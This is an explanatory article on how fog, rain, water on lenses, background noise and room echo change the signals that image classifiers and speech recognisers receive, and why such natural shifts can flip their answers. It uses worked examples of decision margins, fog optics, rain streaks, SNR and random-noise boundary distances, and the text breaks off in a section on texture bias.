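# How rain, fog and background noise mislead image and speech recognition models

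## What is a natural perturbation, and when is an input borderline?

Image recognition models assign labels to pictures, and speech recognition models turn recorded speech into text. Developers build both by machine learning, which means they run a program on many examples with known answers and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match, instead of writing the rules by hand. Once in use, the program receives new inputs. Fog can wash out a picture, rain can streak it, and a busy café can add other voices to a recording. A natural perturbation is a change to an input that comes from ordinary conditions like these rather than from someone trying to cause an error.

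In a small experiment reported in *On the Susceptibility of Deep Neural Networks to Natural Perturbations*, Ozdag, Raj and colleagues (2019) added computer-generated fog to street photographs and ran Inception, a widely used image classifier, on each photograph before and after. Inception labelled one clear scene a minivan but labelled the same scene a fountain once fog was added.

The photographs came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. Its makers deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow (*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, 2016), so Ozdag and colleagues generated the bad weather with a program. Two cameras side by side photographed each scene, and the small differences between the two views give an estimate of how far away each object is. The researchers used that estimate to put more fog over distant objects than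 near ones. They could also vary the fog's thickness and the brightness of the light in it. For each photograph, they recorded Inception's label for the clear version and generated several foggy versions. Among the foggy versions that received a different label, they kept the one closest to the original. They measured closeness by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), $20 \log_{10}(D/\text{RMSE})$, where $D$ is the largest possible pixel value and RMSE is the root mean squared difference between the two pictures. A higher PSNR means the pictures are more alike.

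Before the fog was added, Inception had labelled 20 of the 62 listed photographs as cars, 22 as traffic lights and 20 as bikes. Many of the new labels are absurd. Inception relabelled bikes as scuba divers, a submarine and several aircraft carriers, and "parking meter", "spotlight" and "fountain" together account for 24 of the 62 new labels. The fog was easy to see. PSNR ranged from 8.59 to 21.35 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of 37% down to 9% of the full brightness range.

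The experiment shows that plausible fog can change Inception's label for a photograph, but not how often fog causes errors. Inception had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels, while Cityscapes has its own images and its own 30 categories, such as road, sidewalk and rider. Ozdag and colleagues therefore compared Inception's label for the foggy image with its label for the clear one, not with a correct answer. In one listed case the fog changed "traffic light" to "minivan", which may not be an error, since a street photograph may well contain both. They listed only photographs where the fog changed the label and did not say how many they tried, so the list yields no error rate. They also assumed, without testing, that people would still recognise the foggy scenes.

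### From scores to an answer

The last layer of an image classifier often puts out one number per label, as *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes. With 1,000 labels there are 1,000 such scores for every picture. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), which is the paper that Ozdag and colleagues cite for their classifier, gives the formula that converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

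$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The label with the highest score also has the highest probability, and the model gives that label as its answer. The formula has no built-in way to abstain, so unless the developers include a label for "none of these", the model must assign a foggy street one of the labels on its list, which partly explains the scuba divers.

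Suppose a toy classifier has two labels, "minivan" and "fountain", and its only input is the picture's contrast $x$, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its minivan score is $0.1x$ and its fountain score is $8 - 0.1x$. Suppose also that fog lowers any picture's contrast by 10 points.

| Picture | Contrast | Minivan score | Fountain score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 90 | 9.0 | −1.0 | minivan |
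| A, fog | 80 | 8.0 | 0.0 | minivan |
| B, clear | 46 | 4.6 | 3.4 | minivan |
| B, fog | 36 | 3.6 | 4.4 | fountain |

The two scores are equal at a contrast of 40. This is the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a model switches from one answer to another. The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest decision boundary: 50 points for picture A and 6 for picture B. The same fog changes the label of B but not of A. B is a borderline input, meaning its margin is so small that a modest change in conditions can change the answer. The probabilities do not make this obvious, because the formula above gives B 0.77 for "minivan" in clear air and 0.69 for "fountain" in fog, both well above 0.5.

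"Borderline" has no sharp limit, since it depends on how large a change we call modest. A light mist that lowers B's score by 5 points doesn't change its label. The margin also depends on both the picture and the model. A second classifier with its boundary at 20 would give B a comfortable margin of 26 points, so no picture is borderline for every model.

A real photograph has many thousands of pixel values instead of one contrast figure, so finding the nearest point of the boundary is hard. It is easier to measure how far an input can go in one kind of change before the label flips, which is in effect what Ozdag and colleagues did with fog. One car photograph changed its label at a PSNR of 21.35, in fairly thin, dim fog. Another kept its label until 8.59, in the thickest and brightest fog on their list. The first was therefore much closer to the boundary when the change was fog. The comparison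 is rough because PSNR depends on the photograph's original brightness as well as on the fog.

At each step, a speech recogniser computes a score for every possible token, which is a short word or piece of a word. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared several recognisers using greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing a token, which takes the one with the highest score. Each step has its own decision boundaries, so noise may turn "fifteen" into "fifty" and leave the rest of the sentence intact.

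Speech recognisers differ in the information they use to compute the scores. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) models do not model how one piece of output text depends on another, which makes them prone to linguistic mistakes. Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, predicts each token from the sound and the text so far. Context can therefore help it recognise a word obscured by noise, but one wrong token can also make the next one wrong.

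### A changed input with an unchanged correct answer

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. The fog experiment combines two shifts, one from ImageNet's photographs to street scenes recorded from a moving car, and the other from clear air to fog. The shift to street scenes may have left many photographs with small margins even in clear air, and the experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the fog.

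A natural perturbation changes the input but leaves the correct answer the same. A minivan in fog is still a minivan, and a speaker has said the same words whether or not a lorry went past. A tester can therefore apply the clear picture's label to every foggy copy and count any other output as an error. Other kinds of shift affect the answers themselves. Snowploughs become more common in winter, which changes the mix of correct answers, and a road authority can give an old sign a new meaning, which changes the rule that links picture to answer.

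Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues (2025), in *AVROBUSTBENCH*, applied this method to video clips with sound. They drew raindrops on the frames, added recordings of hard rain to the soundtrack, and kept the original label. This rain is a synthetic corruption, meaning weather or noise that a program adds to a clean image or recording, usually at graded levels of severity. They measured accuracy, the share of inputs for which a model's output matches the correct label. On one of their sets, with 32 classes, a model named EquiAV scored 86.0% on clean clips and 67.1% in the heaviest rain. Newer systems also do worse in rain. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), 23 open video models averaged 72.0% on driving questions with clean footage and 63.2% on the same questions with rain.

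When nobody knows the correct label, testers measure consistency instead, which is the share of inputs that a model labels the same way before and after the change. Ozdag and colleagues checked this property. Consistency differs from accuracy because a model that gives the same wrong label before and after fog is added is still perfectly consistent. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that under random pixel noise, one model was correct more often than another but also changed its labels more often.

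For speech, the usual measure is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn left at the bridge" and the transcript reads "turn left at a fridge", two of five words are wrong and the WER is 40%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors but not as words spoken. In the tests by de Oliveira and colleagues, Whisper sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and its worst result corresponds to a WER of 2,161%, or more than 21 errors for every word spoken.

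### Who or what selects the change

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes or chooses to make a model err. In the classic version, an attacker uses the model's outputs to find a pattern, often too faint for a person to notice, that moves a picture across the decision boundary. Weather does not depend on the model's outputs. Fog affects every picture taken in it, wherever the decision boundaries lie, and many pictures are far enough from a boundary that their classification doesn't change.

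Whether a perturbation is natural or adversarial depends on how it was selected, not on how it looks, so fog can be either. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020), researchers generated foggy images to mislead models that steer cars, so the images are adversarial even though they look like weather. The 2019 experiment is harder to classify. Ozdag and colleagues stress that nobody crafted their images maliciously and that such fog could occur in the real world, yet they also call the images adversarial. Both descriptions are partly right, because the fog is of an ordinary kind but the researchers selected their 62 images deliberately, trying a range of settings and keeping the ones that changed the label.

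Shen and colleagues treat robustness to ordinary corruption as a question of average performance and adversarial robustness as one of worst-case performance. A search for the mildest fog that fools a classifier is closer to the worst case. To estimate how often fog causes errors on the road, one would need a sample of photographs taken in fog as it naturally occurs, including those the classifier gets right. The search is still useful to testers, because a fleet of cars that drives in fog often enough will eventually encounter rare bad conditions too.

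### What people can still recognise

Only some of the errors a model makes in bad conditions are defects. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's either. To find the limit for such changes, they ran recognition tests with about 2,000 people and placed each altered picture on a scale of visual change from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (nothing of the original left). They set the limit for artificial frost at 0.84, so people can evidently make out a picture through a lot of frost. Up to that limit, a model's accuracy should not drop.

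When people can still recognise what is in a picture or recording but the model gets it wrong, the model is at fault, because people's success shows that the input contains enough information for the right answer. The foggy minivan is such a case if passers-by would have recognised it. They probably would have, but as noted, this has not been tested.

People also become unsure as fog or noise increases. Shen and colleagues showed corrupted images to 7,718 online participants, for 200 milliseconds each, and asked them to choose among 16 categories. Accuracy fell slowly up to a turning point, which differed by type of corruption, and then much faster. Past that point, a wrong label is weak evidence against a model, because a reasonable person might have given the same one. The short exposure probably makes people look worse than they are, since a driver can keep looking at a shape in the fog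 for a second or two.

The most severe distortions remove the information needed to recognise an image. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) ranked 65 combinations of distortion and severity by how far human accuracy fell. In the most extreme group, people did no better than guessing among 16 categories, which suggests that the images held little or nothing recognisable. A classifier can't be blamed for missing information that an image doesn't contain, though whoever lets a car act on its answer might be.

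If people can recognise a perturbed input, however, the information must be present, but their failure doesn't prove that it is gone. In the same experiments by Shen and colleagues, the three best models were more accurate than people on pictures with very heavy pixel noise. In a speech experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, 20 listeners transcribed recordings in which the noise ranged from slightly louder than the speech to well below it. The listeners' word accuracy (100% minus the WER) was 85.6%. QuartzNet, a small recogniser of the CTC type, managed 58.2% and a large version of Whisper 94.1%, although on clean speech all three had been within four points of one another. The listeners' higher score shows that QuartzNet missed many words that were still recoverable, and Whisper's shows that the noise had destroyed less information than the listeners' errors would suggest.

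Studies disagree about how well models recognise images compared with people. Shen and colleagues found that none of their 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range of corruption. A year later, *LAION-C* (2025) reported that the best vision models now equal or beat people on distorted images. The two tests used different distortions, and those in *LAION-C*, such as stickers and mosaics, have little to do with weather. Even a model that outscores people on average can still mislabel a van in fog that people recognise.

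## What do rain, fog and background noise do to the signal a model receives?

### Fog

Fog droplets are far too small for a camera to show one by one, but together they change a picture in two ways. They scatter away part of the light on its way from an object to the camera, and they scatter daylight from all around into the camera, which lays a pale veil over the scene. Programs that add fog to clear photographs usually rely on Koschmieder's law, a standard equation from atmospheric optics. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, write it as

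$$I(x) = J(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

Here $J(x)$ is the brightness that pixel $x$ would have in clear air, $I(x)$ is its brightness in fog, and $d(x)$ is the distance in metres from the camera to what the pixel shows. The attenuation coefficient $\beta$ is larger in thicker fog. The transmission $t(x)$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The airlight $A$ is the brightness of the fog itself, and every pixel's brightness approaches $A$ as distance grows. When Ozdag and colleagues varied the thickness and brightness of their artificial fog, they in effect varied $\beta$ and $A$.

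Visibility is easier to picture than $\beta$. Meteorologists define it as the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05, leaving 5% of an object's contrast. If $V$ is the visibility, then $e^{-\beta V} = 0.05$, so $\beta \approx 3/V$. Fog is officially defined as visibility below 1 km, which means $\beta$ is above about 0.003 per metre. At a visibility of 150 m, $\beta$ is about 0.02 per metre.

Suppose a car in that fog has a dark door with a brightness of 0.2 and a light panel with a brightness of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the airlight is 0.8. At 50 m, $t$ is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The door then has a brightness of 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63, or about 0.58, and the panel has a brightness of about 0.73. The veil adds the same amount to both, so the fog multiplies the difference between them by $t$.

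| Distance | $t$ | Dark door | Light panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, clear air | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 m | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

An ordinary image file stores brightness in 256 steps, so at 150 m only about five steps separate the door from the panel.

An airlight of 0.8 is realistic for daytime. Mohamed and Huang analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog from two collections and found an average airlight of about 0.64 in one and 0.86 in the other. Its red, green and blue values were nearly equal, because fog droplets are large enough to scatter all colours about equally. Fog therefore looks grey and makes objects look greyer. If a brake light has a red value of 0.9 and a green value of 0.1, the gap of 0.8 between them shrinks to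 0.29 at 50 m.

In a noise-free image, anyone who knows $A$, $\beta$ and the distances could recover the clear picture by subtracting the veil and dividing by $t$. But a camera sensor adds random noise, and dividing by $t$ amplifies that too, by a factor of about seven at 100 m in the example. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *SynFog*, stretched the contrast of a real foggy photograph and found more noise where the fog was denser. Noise can therefore hide the faint differences that fog leaves in the image, and that detail is then lost.

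Xie and colleagues also list what the equation leaves out. It uses a single airlight for the whole scene, so it cannot reproduce the glow around street lamps and headlights and is a poor model of fog at night. It also omits sensor noise and light that bounces off the scene into the fog. In its usual form, it treats the fog as equally thick everywhere. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which used the equation to add fog to Cityscapes, defends uniform fog as a good approximation of real fog, provided that the transmission is accurate for each pixel.

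The realism of simulated fog depends on the distances used to generate it, which are often unreliable. Mohamed and Huang tried a method that fills the gaps between laser range measurements, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, so a program using those values would put far too little fog over it. They instead chose a model that estimates distance from the photograph alone, although its typical error on nearby objects was about twice as large (3.9 m against 1.9 m). It placed the sky between 2 and 10 km away, and this wide range does no harm because everything beyond the visibility limit looks the same. In 440 paired comparisons, people preferred the resulting pictures to those of an established method 93% of the time. The new pictures evidently look better, but the comparisons don't show whether they match real fog.

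Names for fog severity are of little use for comparing studies because researchers define them differently. Xie and colleagues, who follow a Chinese national standard, call fog with a visibility of 150 m "dense", while Mohamed and Huang call it "moderate". *A paired synthetic construction-site image dataset for robust computer vision* (2026) applies "heavy" to visibilities of 300 to 500 m. Numbered scales are no better, since a severity of 3 can stand for very different amounts of distortion even within one benchmark (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, 2026).

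### Falling rain

In *Photometric Model of a Rain Drop*, Garg and Nayar class fog as steady weather and rain as dynamic weather. Fog droplets measure 0.001 to 0.01 millimetres, and each pixel shows the combined effect of many droplets. Raindrops measure 1 to 10 millimetres, so a camera can pick up individual drops, which move.

A transparent raindrop is still visible because it acts as a wide-angle lens, with a field of view of about 165 degrees, and sends a tiny upside-down picture of its surroundings to the camera. The background directly behind the drop fills only a small part of that view, while the sky often fills much of it. Garg and Nayar therefore expected a drop's brightness to depend little on its background. They tested this by filming drops falling under an overcast sky, 3 m in front of a board with six stripes in different shades of grey. The brightness increased sharply on every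 stripe as a drop passed.

Photographs seldom show round drops, because a drop moves while the camera's shutter is open and smears into a streak. *EGVD* (2023) and *GTAV-NightRain* (2022) both set out the model that Garg and Nayar developed for this. A pixel collects light for the exposure time $T$, and the drop covers it for a much shorter time $\tau$. If $E_b$ is the brightness of the background and $E_r$ that of the drop, the streak changes the pixel's brightness by

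$$\Delta I = \frac{\tau}{T}\,(E_r - E_b)$$

Suppose a raindrop with a brightness of 0.9 covers a pixel for 0.6 milliseconds, in front of a road with a brightness of 0.3. At an exposure of 30 milliseconds, which is normal for video, the pixel brightens by only 0.012, or about 3 of the 256 steps. At 2 milliseconds it brightens by 0.18, which is easy to see. If the same drop passes in front of a bright sky at 0.85, the pixel brightens by just 0.015 even at the shorter exposure, which is why streaks show up mainly against dark backgrounds.

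Two cameras can therefore record the same shower quite differently. Garg and Nayar show in *When Does a Camera See Rain?* that a suitable exposure time and depth of field can reduce or even remove the visible rain. A car's camera has fewer usable settings because a long exposure also blurs other traffic.

Most drops are too far away to leave a streak. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that in rain of 50 mm per hour, only 1.24% of the drops would cover a full pixel or more in one driving camera's image. The rest act together like thin fog. They model this distant rain with an attenuation coefficient of $0.312R^{0.67}$, where $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and distances are in kilometres. By the same 5% rule, visibility is about 700 m in rain of 50 mm per hour and about 275 m in an extreme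 200 mm per hour, so even the heavier rain obscures the scene less than the fog in the example above.

To draw rain on a clear photograph, Tremblay and colleagues first estimate the distance to everything in it and add the thin veil. A simulator then works out where each drop larger than 1 mm is and how it moves relative to the camera. For each drop, the program picks a matching streak from a collection of 20, each with ten variants. The variants matter because drops wobble as they fall, which leaves speckles and several smeared highlights within a single streak, as Garg and Nayar describe in *Photorealistic rendering of rain streaks*. The program bends the streak to fit the drop's path, brightens it according to the surrounding light, blurs it if the drop would be out of focus, and blends it into the picture. A drop gathers light from a much wider angle than the camera does, so the program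 has to guess what lies outside the frame.

### Water on the glass and on the road

A drop on a lens or windscreen is very close to a camera focused on the distance, so it appears as a blurred blob showing a shrunken, displaced piece of the scene. Fog fades a road sign, but a drop covering the sign replaces it with another part of the scene, while the picture a few pixels away stays sharp. The drop may also stay in place for many frames, whereas a rain streak is gone by the next one.

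*Learning from synthetic photorealistic raindrop for single image raindrop removal* describes a program that simulates raindrops on glass. It scatters 50 to 70 drops over an imaginary sheet of glass in front of a clear Cityscapes photograph, traces light rays from the camera through the drops to the photograph, and then blurs the areas the drops occupy with a disk 7 to 20 pixels wide. The program ignores the bending of light in the glass itself, and because the scene is a flat photograph, the drops have no real surroundings to gather light from. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) uses a faster method that looks up a precomputed displacement for each point on a drop instead of tracing the light.

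Rain also changes how surfaces look. A film of water on a road traps some of the light that the surface would otherwise scatter back, so the road absorbs more light and looks darker. If the film is smooth, it also reflects like a mirror, so headlights, poles and other cars appear upside down in the road, and glare can hide the lane markings.

Tremblay and colleagues' streak-drawing program leaves out all of this, as well as the clouds, so they also trained a network to convert clear pictures into rainy ones, using clear and rainy photographs of different scenes. It learned to add a wet sheen and gloomy light, but it made mistakes. In one picture, it added the reflection of a pole to the middle of a street that had no pole. It also blurred whole pictures, probably because many of its rainy training photographs showed blurred drops on the lens. The researchers also couldn't control how much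 rain it added. In a third version, they drew streaks on the network's pictures.

Sixty-seven people judged how realistic the rain looked. On a scale from 0 to 1, real photographs scored 0.77, the network's pictures 0.68, the combined version 0.52 and the drawn streaks alone 0.44. Evidently, impossible reflections bother people less than a dry road in a downpour. The network's pictures may still not be a better test for a model, because a model may rely on details that people overlook.

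Tremblay and colleagues used real rainy photographs from nuScenes, a large collection of driving scenes. The photographs are dark, with heavy cloud and out-of-focus drops on the lens, but no visible falling rain. A test that only adds rain streaks to clear pictures would miss nearly everything that rain did to those photographs.

### Noise and echo in a recording

A microphone records how air pressure rises and falls over time, and the resulting curve is the waveform. Sounds from different sources add up in the air, so noise adds to the speech. A room has another effect. Its walls return delayed, weaker copies of each sound, which people hear as reverberation. With $s$ for the speech, $n$ for the noise and $h_k$ for the strength of the copy that arrives after a delay of $k$ time steps, the microphone records

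$$y(t) = \sum_k h_k\, s(t-k) + n(t)$$

The sum is called a convolution. It contains only speech, but sounds from a moment ago overlap with the current ones.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech $P_s$ with the power of the noise $P_n$, in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_s}{P_n}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 0 dB, speech and noise are equally strong. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. Speaking louder improves the SNR but doesn't help with reverberation, because the echoes get louder along with the voice.

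In a room where a sound takes 0.6 seconds to fade by 60 dB, it fades by 10 dB every tenth of a second. If a vowel is 20 dB stronger than the consonant after it, then a tenth of a second after the vowel stops, its echo is still about 10 dB stronger than the consonant. The echo therefore covers up part of the word even when the room has no background noise.

Many speech recognisers work from a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other, instead of the raw waveform. To make one, a program cuts the recording into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long with a new one starting every 10 milliseconds, and measures the power of each slice in several dozen frequency bands. It then takes the logarithm of each power, because the strongest parts of speech can have thousands of times the power of the faintest.

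Because of the logarithm, noise affects weak and strong sounds very differently. Noise with a power of 10 in one band adds 10, on average, to the power of the speech in that band, although in any single slice the two waves may reinforce or partly cancel each other.

| Speech power | Speech plus noise | Rise in the logarithmic value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10.4 dB |
| 10 | 20 | 3.0 dB |
| 100 | 110 | 0.4 dB |
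| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.04 dB |

Noise hides weak sounds, an effect called masking, but barely changes strong ones. It also shrinks the differences between weak sounds. Two sounds with powers of 1 and 2 are 3 dB apart in a quiet room. Noise with a power of 10 raises them to 11 and 12, which are only 0.4 dB apart. Sounds with powers of 1,000 and 2,000 remain about 3 dB apart in the same noise. Vowels tend to be strong, while consonants such as "f" and "th" are weak, so noise masks the consonants first. A listener or a recogniser may still catch the vowel in "fin" but be unable to tell the word from "thin".

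The SNR of a whole recording doesn't show which frequencies the noise covers or when it occurs. Imagine the same speech recorded with two different noises, each with a total power of 100 across ten frequency bands. A hiss might put 10 into every band and mask weak sounds in all of them, while an engine's rumble might put all 100 into the lowest band and leave the other nine clean. Both recordings have the same SNR, but the hiss would probably mask far more consonants. Timing matters just as much, since a door slam can fall in a pause or in the middle of somebody's name without changing the average SNR.

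### Kinds of background sound

Steady noise, such as the sound of a fan, tyres on a motorway or rain on a car roof, changes little from one second to the next. It raises the background level of the spectrogram and masks quieter speech sounds. A program can measure the noise in the pauses between words and subtract the estimate, but this does not recover the sounds it masked.

Competing speech is less even than steady noise. The other person pauses, and the wanted voice comes through clearly in those gaps, so a single background voice may mask less than a steady noise of the same power. But the background is also speech, and nothing in the sound itself shows which voice to transcribe. A recogniser may accurately transcribe the conversation at the next table, and each of those words counts as an error if the tester wanted only the first speaker. With a dozen voices at once, the gaps fill up,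 the words blur together, and the babble begins to behave more like steady noise.

Music falls somewhere in between. A held note, like a vowel, concentrates its power in narrow frequency bands at multiples of its pitch. A drumbeat is a short burst, like a "t" or a "k". Songs with lyrics also add words that the speaker didn't say.

Some recordings contain only noise, such as an idling engine or an open phone line, so there is no speech to mask. The correct transcript is empty, and anything else is a hallucinated transcript, meaning text that a speech recogniser writes although nobody said it. The usual measures don't work for these recordings, because the SNR has no finite value when the speech power is zero and the word error rate would be divided by zero words. Testers have to count how often the recogniser writes anything instead.

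Testers usually make noisy speech by adding recorded noise to a clean recording and adjusting the noise level to reach the SNR they want. To imitate a room, they convolve the speech with echoes measured in a real room. The calculation is correct, but the mixture, like rain drawn onto a photo, omits some real effects. People raise their voices and stretch their vowels in noisy places, but not when recording in a quiet studio. Phones also filter out noise before a recogniser receives the sound, and the filter can damage the speech.

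Adding noise to well-known recordings can make a speech recogniser look better at coping with noise than it is. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recognisers on public recordings from the European Parliament after silencing some of the spoken numbers. The highest-scoring recognisers could still produce the exact numbers given in the official transcript. They had evidently learned to match these particular recordings to their transcripts, and in several models such habits persisted when the researchers added noise and reverberation. New recordings are a safer basis for testing, so the researchers collected some from June 2026.

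### Where the two senses meet and part

Fog and steady noise change a model's input in similar ways. Each adds roughly the same amount to neighbouring parts of the signal and shrinks the differences between them, so faint detail, such as the lettering on a distant sign or the sound of an "f", disappears first. Each also shifts the averages. In the fog example, the mean brightness of the door and the panel rises from 0.40 to 0.65 at 50 m, and in the noise example, the weakest band rises from 1 to 11. Even where the outline of a car or a word survives, the values may lie outside the usual range in the training data.

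Other conditions add patterns to the signal, some of which resemble what a model is built to detect. For example, a car's reflection in a wet road is shaped like a car, and background noise can include words spoken at the next table.

Fog weakens the light from an object before it reaches the camera, whereas noise adds to the speech without weakening it. A drop on the lens can hide a traffic light completely, but noise has a similar effect only when it is loud enough to overload the microphone. The damage varies with an object's position and distance in a picture, and with time and frequency in a recording. Moving closer helps with both, but the improvement follows different rules. Going from 100 m to 50 m in the example fog nearly triples the contrast, while halving the distance between a speaker and a microphone in the open air raises the SNR by about 6 dB, whatever the starting distance.

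Becker and colleagues recommend describing each change to a picture by both its cause and its visible effect, because changes that look alike can affect a model differently. An out-of-focus lens, a moving camera and smoothing software all produce blur, but a model that copes with one kind may fail on another. The same is true of sound. Speech recorded near a fan can have the same SNR as speech recorded in a crowded café, but a recogniser that copes with the fan may still transcribe the café's other customers.

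## Why can a shift that nobody designed change the model's answer?

### Noise and the distance to the boundary

The toy classifier that chose between "minivan" and "fountain" had one input, contrast, so a change could only move a picture towards the decision boundary or away from it. Even a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, a red, a green and a blue one for each pixel. Most ways of changing those values run almost parallel to the boundary. Adding random noise is one way to estimate how far away the boundary is.

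Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier, which multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its decision boundary is flat. Suppose we make many noisy copies of one picture by adding a random number to each value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can change the label. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the picture has. If the boundary is at distance $r$, the share of copies that land beyond it is $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

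$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has $\sigma = 0.1$ and a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a picture, then the boundary is about 0.23 from the original, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{N}$ for a picture with $N$ values. For 3,072 values, that is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54. So the classifier can give the right label for 99% of random changes of that length even though an error lies more than 20 times closer. With only three values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17 and would usually be too short to reach the boundary.

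Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula applies to networks for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network mislabelled 1% of the noisy copies, then used an attack program to search for the nearest mislabelled picture. Most results were close to the linear prediction. The largest departures came from a network trained on adversarial perturbations, whose boundaries were farther away than the formula predicts. The attack program can miss errors, so the measured distances are upper limits on the true distances.

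One of their examples is a photograph of a panda. When noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ was added, the model labelled 0.1% of the copies "miniature poodle", which puts the poodle boundary at a distance of about 0.25. The search found a poodle error at 0.19, which is reasonably close. But when the search could look for any wrong label, it found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so the distance to one wrong label doesn't show how far away the others are.

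### Why weather differs from random noise

Random noise raises some pixel values and lowers others, while fog shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction. If a detector inside a network adds up 100 pixel values and noise changes each by 0.1, up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the sum moves by about 1. If fog brightens every pixel by 0.1, the sum moves by 10. That brightening would not affect a detector that responds to edges by subtracting the left half of the patch from the right half, although fog also reduces contrast, which would weaken the detector's output. The effect of fog therefore depends on how the model combines pixels.

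A change moves the input towards a flat boundary by the change's length times the cosine of its angle to the normal, the direction that points straight at the boundary. The table applies this formula to changes of length 5.54 when the boundary is 0.23 away.

| Change | Cosine with the normal | Movement towards the boundary | New label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical random noise | about ±0.018 | about ±0.10 | no |
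| Random noise that just reaches the boundary | 0.042 | 0.23 | at the limit |
| Structured shift | 0.05 | 0.28 | yes |
| Structured shift in the opposite direction | −0.05 | −0.28 | no |
| Worst-case direction | 1 | 5.54 | yes |

The 0.05 is an invented figure, but it shows how little alignment a shift needs to cross the boundary. It corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees from the perpendicular, so the shift runs almost parallel to the boundary. A length of 5.54 means a typical pixel change of 10% of the brightness range, about the same as the mildest fog on Ozdag and colleagues' list. The sign of the alignment also matters, because some fog will push a picture deeper into the region with the correct label.

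If a model mislabels a picture with random noise added, it will probably label a second noisy copy correctly, because the new noise shifts the pixel values in a different direction. A mistake caused by fog will probably recur in a second photograph of the same scene, because the same fog alters both photographs in nearly the same way.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed changes that range from random to worst-case. If the boundary between labels is flat enough, a change in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the shortest change that alters the label, where $N$ is the number of values in the input. For a photograph of the size ImageNet networks use, that factor is about 400. It falls to $\sqrt{N/m}$ when a search can use any combination of $m$ random directions, so a search through 1% of the directions needs a change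 only ten times as long as the worst case. They tested this on four networks with 1,000 pictures each, and the measured lengths were on average between 0% and 10% above the prediction.

Fawzi and colleagues also tried patterns with an obvious structure. They overlaid one picture with the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many sizes and positions, and found a combination that was too faint to see but made a network answer "pineapple". Rain streaks and fog also belong to restricted families of patterns, but nobody selects them to fool a network, as the researchers did with their words. The theory therefore gives no error rate for rain or fog.

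An accidental change in Ford and colleagues' tests shows how much structure can matter. They tested an Inception network on ImageNet pictures with heavy pixel noise, and it labelled 57% of them correctly. On the public version of the same test, which stores the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files, it labelled only 10% correctly and classified a space shuttle as a submarine. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody compressed the files to fool the model.

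Fog or compression can change a model's answer by moving an input across one of the model's decision boundaries. Training determines where those boundaries lie, so to explain why these changes cross them, we have to look at which features models learn to use.

### Texture and fine detail

Until around 2020, most image classifiers were convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether such networks recognise objects by their shape or by their surface. They used a program to make 1,280 images in which one object had the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, shape accounted for 95.9% of people's answers and 22.1% of those from ResNet-50, a standard convolutional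 network.

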